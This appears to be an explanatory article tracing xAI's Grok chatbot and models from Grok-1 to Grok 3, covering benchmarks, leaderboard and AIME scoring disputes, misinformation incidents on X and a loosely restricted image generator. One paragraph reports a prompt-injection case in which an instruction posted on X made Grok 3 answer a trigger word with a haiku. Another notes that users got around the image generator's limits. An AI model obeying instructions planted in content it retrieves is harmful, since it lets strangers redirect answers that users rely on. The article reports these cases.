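# Elon Musk's Grok models from Grok-1 to Grok 4 and their reception

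## Why Musk launched Grok, and how good Grok-1 was (2023 to spring 2024)

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, launched in November 2023 and built into X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Grok is also the name of the language models behind the chatbot. Grok-1 was followed by Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July 2025, and newer versions since. All the models up to Grok 4 came out under the xAI name, before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. The business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

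A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, numerical settings that training adjusts and that number in the billions in large models. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, trains the model to make these predictions on an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a paragraph but has not yet learned to hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, often with people rating or correcting its answers, before they offer it as a chatbot. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score.

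### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. He invested early and co-chaired the board, then resigned from it in early 2018. OpenAI said at the time that this would avoid a conflict with Tesla, Musk's car company, which was doing more AI work. Musk later added that Tesla and OpenAI were competing for some of the same people and that he disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023).

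His complaints after that were partly about money and control. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft later invested some $13 billion in it (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). By February 2023 Musk was calling OpenAI a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*). He also objected on political grounds, writing in December 2022 that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that the danger was "deadly".

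In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. He repeated the idea in July, saying that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech*). But an AI could be interested in humanity without wishing it well. xAI's later description of Grok-1 also doesn't point to a training method that would produce curiosity. The company described a model that learned by predicting the next piece of text, as its competitors' models did.

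Musk had already registered a company, X.AI Corp, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. That same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. He later said that he had signed "knowing it was futile" and had wanted to be on record (Pringle, 2023, *Meet Grok*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI startup Inflection, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while speeding up one's own effort.

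xAI introduced itself publicly on 12 July 2023 with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" and a team of twelve men, Musk included. Most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Jimmy Ba, one of the best known, had co-written the 2014 paper on "Adam", a standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. So the company had serious researchers from the start, whatever one makes of the mission statement.

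### A chatbot with a "rebellious streak"

On 3 November 2023 Musk announced that xAI would release its first AI to a select group the next day, writing, "In some important respects, it is the best that currently exists." xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) said that Grok was modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction series about a guidebook to space. It said Grok had "a rebellious streak", would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and was unsuitable for people who "hate humor". In a podcast interview quoted in Built In's *Grok*, Musk called Adams's work philosophy "disguised as a book on humor". The name Grok comes from Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it deeply.

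In practice, Grok's rebelliousness was mostly a matter of tone. Asked about Hillary Clinton's email scandal, it opened with "Alright, buckle up, buttercup" and then gave an uncontroversial account, including the absence of evidence of intentional wrongdoing. Vice's *Elon Musk’s ‘GrokAI’ Is Beating the Competition In Generating Cringe* included that example and, judging from screenshots, found the chatbot about as funny as an internet forum in 2011. Other early screenshots showed Grok swearing on request and discussing at length whether to scoop out a bagel. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called it unfunny and compared it to the party game Cards Against Humanity. She also noticed that it never directed its aggression at the person asking, though a really funny person might. Even on politics, Grok differed less from ChatGPT than the advertising implied, since an early test placed its answers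 slightly further to the left.

Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) credited xAI with "a healthy pace of development" but described a sarcastic chatbot as an odd first product from a company that had promised safe AI. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, was less concerned about Grok's jokes than about its use of posts from X, which had a reputation for poor moderation.

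Musk promoted that access to X more than any other feature, calling it "a massive advantage over other models". A language model's own knowledge stops when its training data stops, but Grok could search X and use recent posts in its answers. By then, though, ChatGPT could search the web. A model with search can also still make things up, and xAI warned at launch that Grok "can still generate false or contradictory information".

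Reporters at Vice found many false claims in Grok's answers when X opened it to paying subscribers in December 2023. The chatbot had a "regular mode" and a "fun mode", which was the default. Vice's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Pushing Misinformation and Legitimizing Conspiracies* describes asking fun mode what was happening in Gaza that day. It replied that Israel and Hamas had agreed to a ceasefire after 11 days of fighting. There was no ceasefire at the time. A real one had ended 11 days of fighting in May 2021, so Grok was probably repeating old training text as news, an error that live access should have prevented. Regular mode also invented events, but it did better on conspiracy theories. It correctly described one as debunked, while fun mode placed the truth "somewhere in the middle". Vice tried only a handful of questions, so its test gives no error rate, but it does suggest that the joking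 persona made Grok less likely to reject false claims outright. xAI removed fun mode in December 2024.

### What the benchmarks showed

The launch post also included test scores, which were more modest than Musk's boast. xAI had begun with a 33-billion-parameter prototype, Grok-0, and spent about two months improving it into Grok-1. The natural comparisons were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had powered ChatGPT at its debut a year earlier, and GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. Claude 2 was a model from Anthropic, another AI company.

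| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python programming tasks) | 48.1% | 63.2% | 70% | 67% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics word problems) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 23.5% | 23.9% | not given | 42.5% |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, 2023 | 41% | 59% | 55% | 68% |

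Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 on all four standard benchmarks, narrowly on MMLU and MATH and clearly on programming. GPT-4 beat Grok-1 on all four, by a wide margin in mathematics. The gap was smallest in programming, where GPT-4 solved about six more of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Claude 2 was also ahead of Grok-1 wherever the table has a standard score for it, although the MMLU comparison is uneven because Claude 2 was allowed to reason step by step before answering.

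xAI claimed only that Grok-1 surpassed the other models "in its compute class", meaning those trained with a similar amount of computing, and named GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1 among them. Even that was slightly generous. Inflection-1, from Hoffman's startup, tied with Grok-1 on GSM8k at 62.9% and trailed it on MMLU by 0.3 points. If Grok was "the best that currently exists" in some respect, the respect was not on this list. Perhaps Musk meant the access to X.

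The Hungarian exam was a sensible addition. The standard benchmarks are online, so a model may have been trained on the questions, in which case a good score partly reflects memory. xAI said it could not rule this out for Grok-1. Its staff therefore used a national exam published at the end of May 2023, which they said was after xAI had collected its training data. They gave the models the same prompt and marked the answers by hand. Grok-1 and Claude 2 each earned a C, and GPT-4 earned a B.

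TechCrunch reported at launch that Grok-1's training data included web text up to the third quarter of 2023, and a summer or autumn cutoff would mean the exam was online before xAI finished gathering text. That does not mean Grok-1 was trained on the exam, but it weakens the assurance that it wasn't. The results still count mildly in Grok-1's favour. Claude 2 led it by 25 points on GSM8k but fell 4 points behind on the new exam, while Grok-1's lead over GPT-3.5 grew from 6 points to 18. This is roughly what one would expect if Grok-1's mathematics scores depended less than its rivals' on questions similar to those in the training data. However, this was a single exam, and xAI, which had a stake in the result, marked it.

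### The open release of March 2024

Pringle noted at launch that it was unclear whether anyone independent had verified xAI's scores. Outsiders could check for themselves from 17 March 2024, when the company released the model online. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the download contained the architecture and the weights, which are the trained values of the model's 314 billion parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence let anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. Grok-1 was several times the size of the leading models then available to download.

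Grok-1 is a "mixture of experts" model. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Grok-1 instead has eight parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing mechanism that picks two of them for each token. It therefore uses only about a quarter of its parameters, or some 79 billion, at a time, which greatly reduces computation. All eight experts must still be held in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, put the download at 318 gigabytes and judged that running the model would take about as much graphics memory. In practice that meant eight of the most expensive processors then in common use, so few hobbyists could try it.

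xAI published a short program for running the model but not the code used to train it, and described the training data only as "a large amount of text data". Outsiders could use and adapt Grok-1, but they could not reproduce it or check what it had been trained on. The released version was the base model as it stood in October 2023, before the further training that turned it into the Grok chatbot on X.

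When xAI released Grok-1, Musk was suing OpenAI, partly over its refusal to publish its models. He had long argued that the "Open" in its name, which he said he had chosen, was a promise of open source. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) suggested that the release might be a reaction to the lawsuit. Publishing the model also spared Musk questions about why his own company kept it closed. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Grok-1 was less useful than its size suggested because, according to The Decoder, many open models had already reached the level of GPT-3.5.

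### An outside test, and how far it reaches

Engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research nonprofit, tested Grok-1 within days of its release. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared it with two leading open models, Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) and Mixtral (a mixture of experts with 47 billion). Grok-1 ran so slowly that they used only three of MMLU's 57 subjects. The table adds the number of MMLU questions in each subject. The published percentages fit these counts. For example, Grok-1's score of 39.63% in the first subject matches 107 right answers out of 270.

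| MMLU subject | Questions | Llama-2 | Mixtral | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 270 | 35.6% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| Global facts | 100 | 48% | 51% | 44% |

Asif and colleagues called Grok-1's results "underwhelming" for a model that needed so much hardware, and concluded that it fell short of the best open models. The data are too limited to support the second conclusion. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share (the typical size of the variation due to chance) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 questions and scores in the forties, this is about 5 percentage points for each model and about 7 for the difference between two. Chance could therefore easily produce leads as large as Mixtral's 5 and 7 points, and Grok-1 was ahead by three answers in the subject with the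 most questions.

Adding the subjects together does not change this. Grok-1 got 192 of the 470 questions right, Mixtral 201 and Llama-2 184. Because the models answered the same questions, the comparison is somewhat more precise than the formula implies, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Mixtral's nine-answer lead over Grok-1 would be convincing only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 21 questions. Models that miss more than half of a four-option test almost certainly differ in this way on far more questions than that.

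The remark about hardware still holds. Grok-1 had nearly seven times as many parameters as Mixtral, and a buyer of that much equipment would want a visible lead, which the Vector test did not find. But the test covered only two mathematics papers and a quiz on facts. It left out programming, where Grok-1 did best by xAI's own figures. Those figures also put Grok-1 about 4 points above Llama-2 on the whole of MMLU, which has some 14,000 questions, so the gap is too large to be luck. The Vector test shows at most that Grok-1 was about as good as much smaller open models in three subjects.

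The same team measured how offensive the model's writing was. They gave it openings likely to lead to offensive text, let it continue, and had an automatic rater score the results. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, against 0.378 for Mixtral, 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4 (lower scores are less offensive). Asif and colleagues wondered whether xAI had intended this, given the talk of Grok's rebellious streak. That seems unlikely. A base model continues text in the tone in which it starts, and, as the team pointed out, OpenAI had given its two models later training that discourages this. Mixtral also scored slightly worse than Grok-1, though nobody had advertised it as rebellious.

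### Grok-1.5

At the end of March 2024, soon after it became possible to test Grok-1, xAI announced its replacement, Grok-1.5. The new model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, or about 96,000 words, compared with 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, for Grok-1. xAI also reported better results in mathematics, with scores rising from 23.9% to 50.6% on MATH and from 62.9% to 90% on GSM8k. The new MATH score was higher than the one xAI had listed for GPT-4 five months earlier, though GPT-4 was by then a year old. X Premium subscribers got Grok-1.5 in May, but unlike with Grok-1, xAI did not release the weights. In April xAI had also announced Grok-1.5V, a version that could interpret documents, diagrams and photographs, but it never released that model to the public.

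## Grok-2 and Grok 3: catching up with rivals, and the dispute over scores (August 2024 to February 2025)

Musk was already promoting Grok-2 before X's subscribers could use Grok-1.5. Lokmat Times' *AI chatbot 'Grok 2' now in training, will exceed all expectations* (2024) quotes his post of 29 March 2024: "Grok 2 should exceed current AI on all metrics." He planned to release it in May. By July he had moved the date to August, partly because xAI was still removing text written by other language models from its training data, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk delays Grok 2 AI model to August* (2024). He also promised Grok 3 by the end of the year, and said that xAI's new data centre would train the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December". Grok-2 arrived in August, and Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025, about seven weeks late.

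### Grok-2 against its rivals

xAI announced Grok-2 and a smaller model, Grok-2 mini, on 13 August 2024. It offered both to paying subscribers on X, along with an image generator from another company, Black Forest Labs. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) compared them with six rival models on eight benchmarks. The best rival was always either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Grok-1.5 | Grok-2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
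|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| MMLU | 81.3% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 51.0% | 75.5% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| MATH | 50.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| HumanEval | 74.1% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| MMMU (questions with images, many subjects) | 53.6% | 66.1% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 52.8% | 69.0% | 63.8% | 67.7% |
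| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 85.6% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

Grok-2 led on MathVista and trailed the leader on the other seven tests by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. It beat GPT-4o on four of the eight tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. xAI called Grok-2's DocVQA result "state-of-the-art", although Claude was 1.6 points ahead in the same table. VentureBeat's *Grok-2 arrives with image generations* went further and reported that both Grok-2 models beat every other model on all eight tests.

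Musk's forecast looks better if "current AI" means the AI of March 2024. The leading models then included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by xAI's figures Grok-2 beat all three on all eight tests. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so Grok-2, which would have led in the spring, was one of several models near the front by August. That was still fast progress for a company whose first model had competed with GPT-3.5 nine months earlier.

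### Chatbot Arena

xAI also pointed to a public vote. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt and receive answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, or declares a tie or two bad answers, and only then learns which models wrote them. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this means that nobody can judge a model by its reputation. LMSYS, a research organisation, ran the site at the time.

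The votes produce a rating for each model, on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. By the same formula, the higher-rated model would be expected to win 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and 53% with a 20-point lead.

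Companies can enter a model under a false name before they release it, and xAI entered an early Grok-2 as "sus-column-r". Maginative's *xAI launches Grok-2 models with image generation capabilities* (2024) reproduces a 14 August post in which LMSYS announced that the model had come third, level with GPT-4o, after more than 12,000 votes. The model also ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had beaten Grok-2 on six of xAI's eight benchmarks. Voters evidently valued something other than the ability to answer exam questions.

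### Colossus and the "10x" claim

xAI had trained Grok-2 on 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it leased from Oracle. For Grok 3 it built its own cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said that xAI needed its "own hands on the wheel" to outpace its competitors. The cluster started work in July 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and by the launch of Grok 3 it had about 200,000 chips.

Musk said at the launch that Grok 3 took ten times as much computing as Grok-2, according to The Decoder's *Grok 3, the new model from Musk's xAI, wins praise*. Two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) changed the comparison to "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", a group that includes other companies' models. A commenter on *Go Grok Yourself*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called the new wording "highly misleading" and estimated that Grok 3 took about three times as much computing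 as GPT-4o.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, gives figures more favorable to xAI. It puts training at 4.6 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for Grok 3, 3.0 × 10^25 for Grok-2 and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. By these estimates, Grok 3 used about 15 times as much computing as Grok-2 and 12 times as much as GPT-4o. The comparison with Grok-2 is more reliable, since Epoch AI based both figures on hardware, training time and statements from xAI and Musk. It had to infer GPT-4o's figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose computing it knew, so the true ratio to GPT-4o might be nearer five. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations.

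### Teaching Grok to reason

Grok 3 was also xAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had followed with R1 in January 2025. Grok 3 users switched reasoning on with a button marked "Think".

Developers build reasoning models by adding a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps. A program checks each final answer, so nobody has to write worked solutions. Training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. According to xAI, Grok 3 learned this way to backtrack, correct its errors and simplify its steps, and could spend from a few seconds to several minutes on a question.

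Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the results. *Go Grok Yourself* quotes one observer of the launch who found it most interesting that training on those two subjects alone seemed to improve answers in others, such as physics. xAI published too little about its method for outsiders to examine this effect. It released no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing.

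Grok 3 did well even without reasoning. xAI reported a GPQA score of 75.4%, against 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring of the four rivals it listed. Grok 3 led by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, and Google's Gemini 2.0 was slightly ahead on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

### First place, and what it was worth

Four days before the launch, Musk told a conference in Dubai that Grok 3 was at times "scary smart" and outperformed everything released so far, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). He also called it the smartest AI in the world. His best evidence was Chatbot Arena, where an early version of Grok 3 codenamed "chocolate" had taken first place with a rating of 1402, the first rating above 1400. It led in every category, including the one that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

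In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert put Grok 3's lead over the next model at about 20 points. He translated that into winning about 51% of comparisons, though the rating formula gives 53%. By either figure, voters preferred Grok 3 to its nearest rival only a little more often than not.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that votes like the Arena's measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users on typical questions, rather than how well a model performs in long and consequential work. Lambert noted that the Arena favours models that rarely refuse requests, and thought this was part of why Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked lower than its usefulness deserved. The same tendency should have helped Grok, which Musk had advertised as willing to answer anything.

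In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a more technical objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They showed that companies could test several private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Each rating depends partly on luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

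Arena's operators replied in *Our response* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Willison, the programmer who had examined Grok-1's release, was likewise disappointed that an earlier reply from Arena didn't address cherry-picking.

Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these gains depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in after release. It also said any company could test privately, and promised to mark a score as provisional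 if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once.

Even 11 points would be half of Grok 3's lead, and xAI seems to have tested too few versions to gain that much. Arena said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, which suggests three or four for xAI. The best of four equally good versions typically beats their average by less than half as much as the best of fifty does, so on Arena's figures luck would have added about 5 points to xAI's score. Luck probably did not put Grok 3 in first place. These figures cannot show whether xAI had tuned the model to please Arena voters.

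### The AIME 2025 dispute

The argument that did more damage to xAI was about the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. The exam has 30 problems a year across two papers, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2025 problems came out only days before Grok 3 launched, so they were unlikely to have been in its training data.

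xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. It had reached this figure with cons@64, short for "consensus at 64": the model attempts each problem 64 times, and its most common answer counts as its answer. The more usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. xAI's chart gave both for its own models, but for the strongest OpenAI model on it, o3-mini at its "high" effort setting, it gave only pass@1. The scores below are those in Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

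| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high ranked first and the full Grok 3 ranked last, behind its smaller version. The gap between first and last was about three problems.

Voting can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 45% of the time and gives each of 11 wrong answers 5% of the time. With one attempt, it will probably fail. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 29 times and each wrong answer about three times, so the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. The chance that any wrong answer gets as many votes is below one in 100,000.

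The effect depends on the mistakes being scattered, because voting helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the same model instead gave a single wrong answer the other 55% of the time, the vote would pick the right answer only about a fifth of the time. Voting also takes 64 times as much computing, which few users would pay for.

Boris Power, who led applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He wrote that o3-mini was better "in every eval", though he also called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY (2025) reproduced both posts.

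Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published a chart mixing the two measures. But Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI had applied voting to its older model, o1, to show that the new o3-mini could beat it even with a single attempt. xAI had applied voting to the new model it was selling, which gave that model an advantage in the comparison.

Power also overstated his case. According to xAI's figures in *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high without any voting on GPQA, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024. The AIME result counts for less because *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs that AIME 2024 problems had leaked into the training data of leading models.

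Another commenter, who posts as Teortaxes and had shared the disputed chart, thought Grok looked good on it. He wanted more scrutiny of what OpenAI counted as one attempt, because the "high" setting lets o3-mini reason for longer before it answers. A fair comparison would give each model the same amount of computing, but neither company had published the figures needed for one. xAI's headline number did not show that Grok 3 was better at mathematics than o3-mini-high, and xAI's own pass@1 scores suggested that it was worse.

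### What outsiders found

The most detailed early test came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. xAI gave him early access, and he spent about two hours with the model. With Think on, Grok 3 wrote a working program for a hexagonal board like the one in the game Settlers of Catan. He also gave it the paper on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and asked how much computing the training had used. The paper doesn't state the length of the training text in tokens, so the model had to estimate it before calculating the answer. Grok 3 managed this, while o1-pro, which OpenAI sold for $200 a month, failed. Grok 3 also attempted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, while several rivals gave up at once.

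Grok 3 could not decode a message hidden in the characters behind an emoji, even with a strong hint. It produced nonsense when asked to invent tricky tic-tac-toe positions, as did o1-pro. With Think turned off, it answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. DeepSearch, a new feature that searched the web and wrote reports, sometimes cited nonexistent web addresses, and it left xAI off a list of major AI laboratories. Karpathy found no obvious improvement in Grok's humour. Although Grok was supposed to be rebellious, it wrote a page that largely avoided answering whether misgendering someone could be justified to save a million lives.

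Andrej Karpathy concluded that Grok 3 with Think was "somewhere around the state of the art territory" of OpenAI's strongest models, and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*). He called the speed unprecedented for a team that had started about a year earlier. Musk had registered the company in March 2023, so the team had taken closer to two years, but that was still quick.

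Lambert broadly agreed, though he thought Karpathy might be overselling the model slightly. He called Grok 3 a "huge technical achievement" and one of the best models available, but pointed out that xAI had shown very few benchmarks, while models such as R1 launched with 10 to 20. He suspected much of the model's strength came from its size, and judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still trained models more efficiently. OpenAI had also announced clearly better scores for o3, which it had not yet released. Mowshowitz thought Musk had hurried Grok 3 out to claim the top spot before o3 and GPT-4.5 arrived. GPT-4.5 reached the top of the Arena soon after, on 4 March, the same day as a newer entry for Grok 3.

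Systematic testing was not possible until April 2025, when xAI made Grok 3 available through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use a model. AIN's *Elon Musk's xAI makes its flagship Grok 3 model available via API* (2025) lists two versions, the standard Grok 3 and a Grok 3 mini that could reason. It does not list the full model's Think mode, which had produced the disputed 93.3% score.

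Later tests supported some of xAI's figures. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 81.7% for Grok 3 mini, almost exactly the pass@1 score xAI had reported, and 86.7% for o3-mini-high. They averaged four attempts per problem, and the margins of error overlap, so OpenAI's lead may be due to chance. For the standard Grok 3, LLMBase's *Grok 3*, which republishes results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 79.9% on MMLU-Pro, the same as xAI reported. It gives 69.3% on GPQA, six points lower than xAI had claimed. Differences in prompts or in the version tested could explain part of that gap, but even the lower score is above the 65.0% that xAI had listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

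Grok 3, like most of its rivals, did poorly on harder mathematics. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human graders marked complete proofs for the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, where a correct final answer earns little without a sound argument. Grok 3 averaged 2 points out of 42. Few models scored above 5%, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. One of Grok 3's attempts at the first problem was the only perfect solution among the 168 from the lower-scoring models.

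## Grok as a feature of X: its answers, its politics and its failures (December 2023 to July 2025)

As xAI caught up with its rivals, it also made Grok available to more people. In December 2023 only subscribers to Premium+, X's most expensive plan, could use the chatbot. The cheaper Premium plan included it from spring 2024, and free users got limited access on 6 December 2024. A separate website and phone apps followed that winter. On 7 March 2025, X began letting users tag @grok in a public thread and get an answer there that anyone could read.

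### How @grok produces a reply

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 of these exchanges from the first twelve weeks. About 80% of the requests came in the middle of an existing conversation. The commonest were requests for information (36.6%) and requests to check whether something was true (17.8%). A reply takes shape roughly like this:

1. A user tags @grok, usually under someone else's post. X's software passes the request to the model together with text from the thread.
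2. A search of X, and often of the web, adds related posts and pages.
3. The system prompt goes in front of all this. It is a set of standing instructions from xAI, which the company can rewrite at any time without retraining the model.
4. The model continues the combined text, and the software posts the result.

Each of these inputs can change the answer. A hostile thread can set the tone of the reply, and search results can contain false claims or instructions. In February 2025 an X user, Fabian Stelzer, posted an instruction alongside an invented word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". Grok 3 then answered questions containing that word with a haiku about an AI product called glif. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack, because anyone can post there.

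The system prompt is the easiest input for xAI to change, and small edits can have large effects. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". The model's training also matters because it determines how the model responds to its inputs. Chance plays a part too, so the same question can get different answers.

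Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) also measured how often fact-checkers agreed with one another. On 188 posts, they did so 59.3% of the time, while Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. Grok therefore matched a professional's verdict about as often as another professional did, at least on these posts, which were evidently hard to judge.

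Grok usually replied within three minutes, while X's Community Notes, corrections that volunteers write and vote on, took a median of 21 hours to appear on posts that received them. But the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, so most of its mistakes reached very few people.

### False headlines and ballot deadlines

In April 2024 X began using Grok to summarise breaking news on its Explore page, a job previously done by a human team. On 4 April many verified users were spreading a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, and Grok turned it into a headline that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with "heavy missiles". Iran did not attack Israel until nine days later.

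The Columbia Journalism Review describes another summary, in which Grok reported that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses with bricks. Users had apparently been joking about his shooting, since a "brick" is slang for a bad miss. In both cases Grok repeated popular posts as if they were news, a risk that comes with its live access to X.

After President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok falsely told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states and that the Democrats could not replace him there. In August the top election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk, asking that Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. X instead put a link to Vote.gov above Grok's answers, according to Fortune (2024), and the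 officials welcomed the change. The link gave voters a place to check Grok's answers but did not make those answers more accurate.

Grok did better on the German election of February 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found that Grok relied heavily on news media, and suggested that the quality of its answers depended on the work of professional journalists and public broadcasters. Musk soon complained about this reliance.

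### The image generator

The image generator that came with Grok-2 in August 2024 had few restrictions. The Verge used it to make pictures of named politicians, celebrities, copyrighted cartoon characters, terrorism and drug use. The generator refused only a request for a picture of a naked woman. Other users got around its limits and produced images of Musk and Mickey Mouse shooting children.

Musk defended using another company's generator as a stopgap that would let people have some fun while xAI spent a few more months building its own. That did not explain why xAI had added so few limits. xAI released its own generator, Aurora, in December 2024, and it was also permissive with public figures and copyrighted characters.

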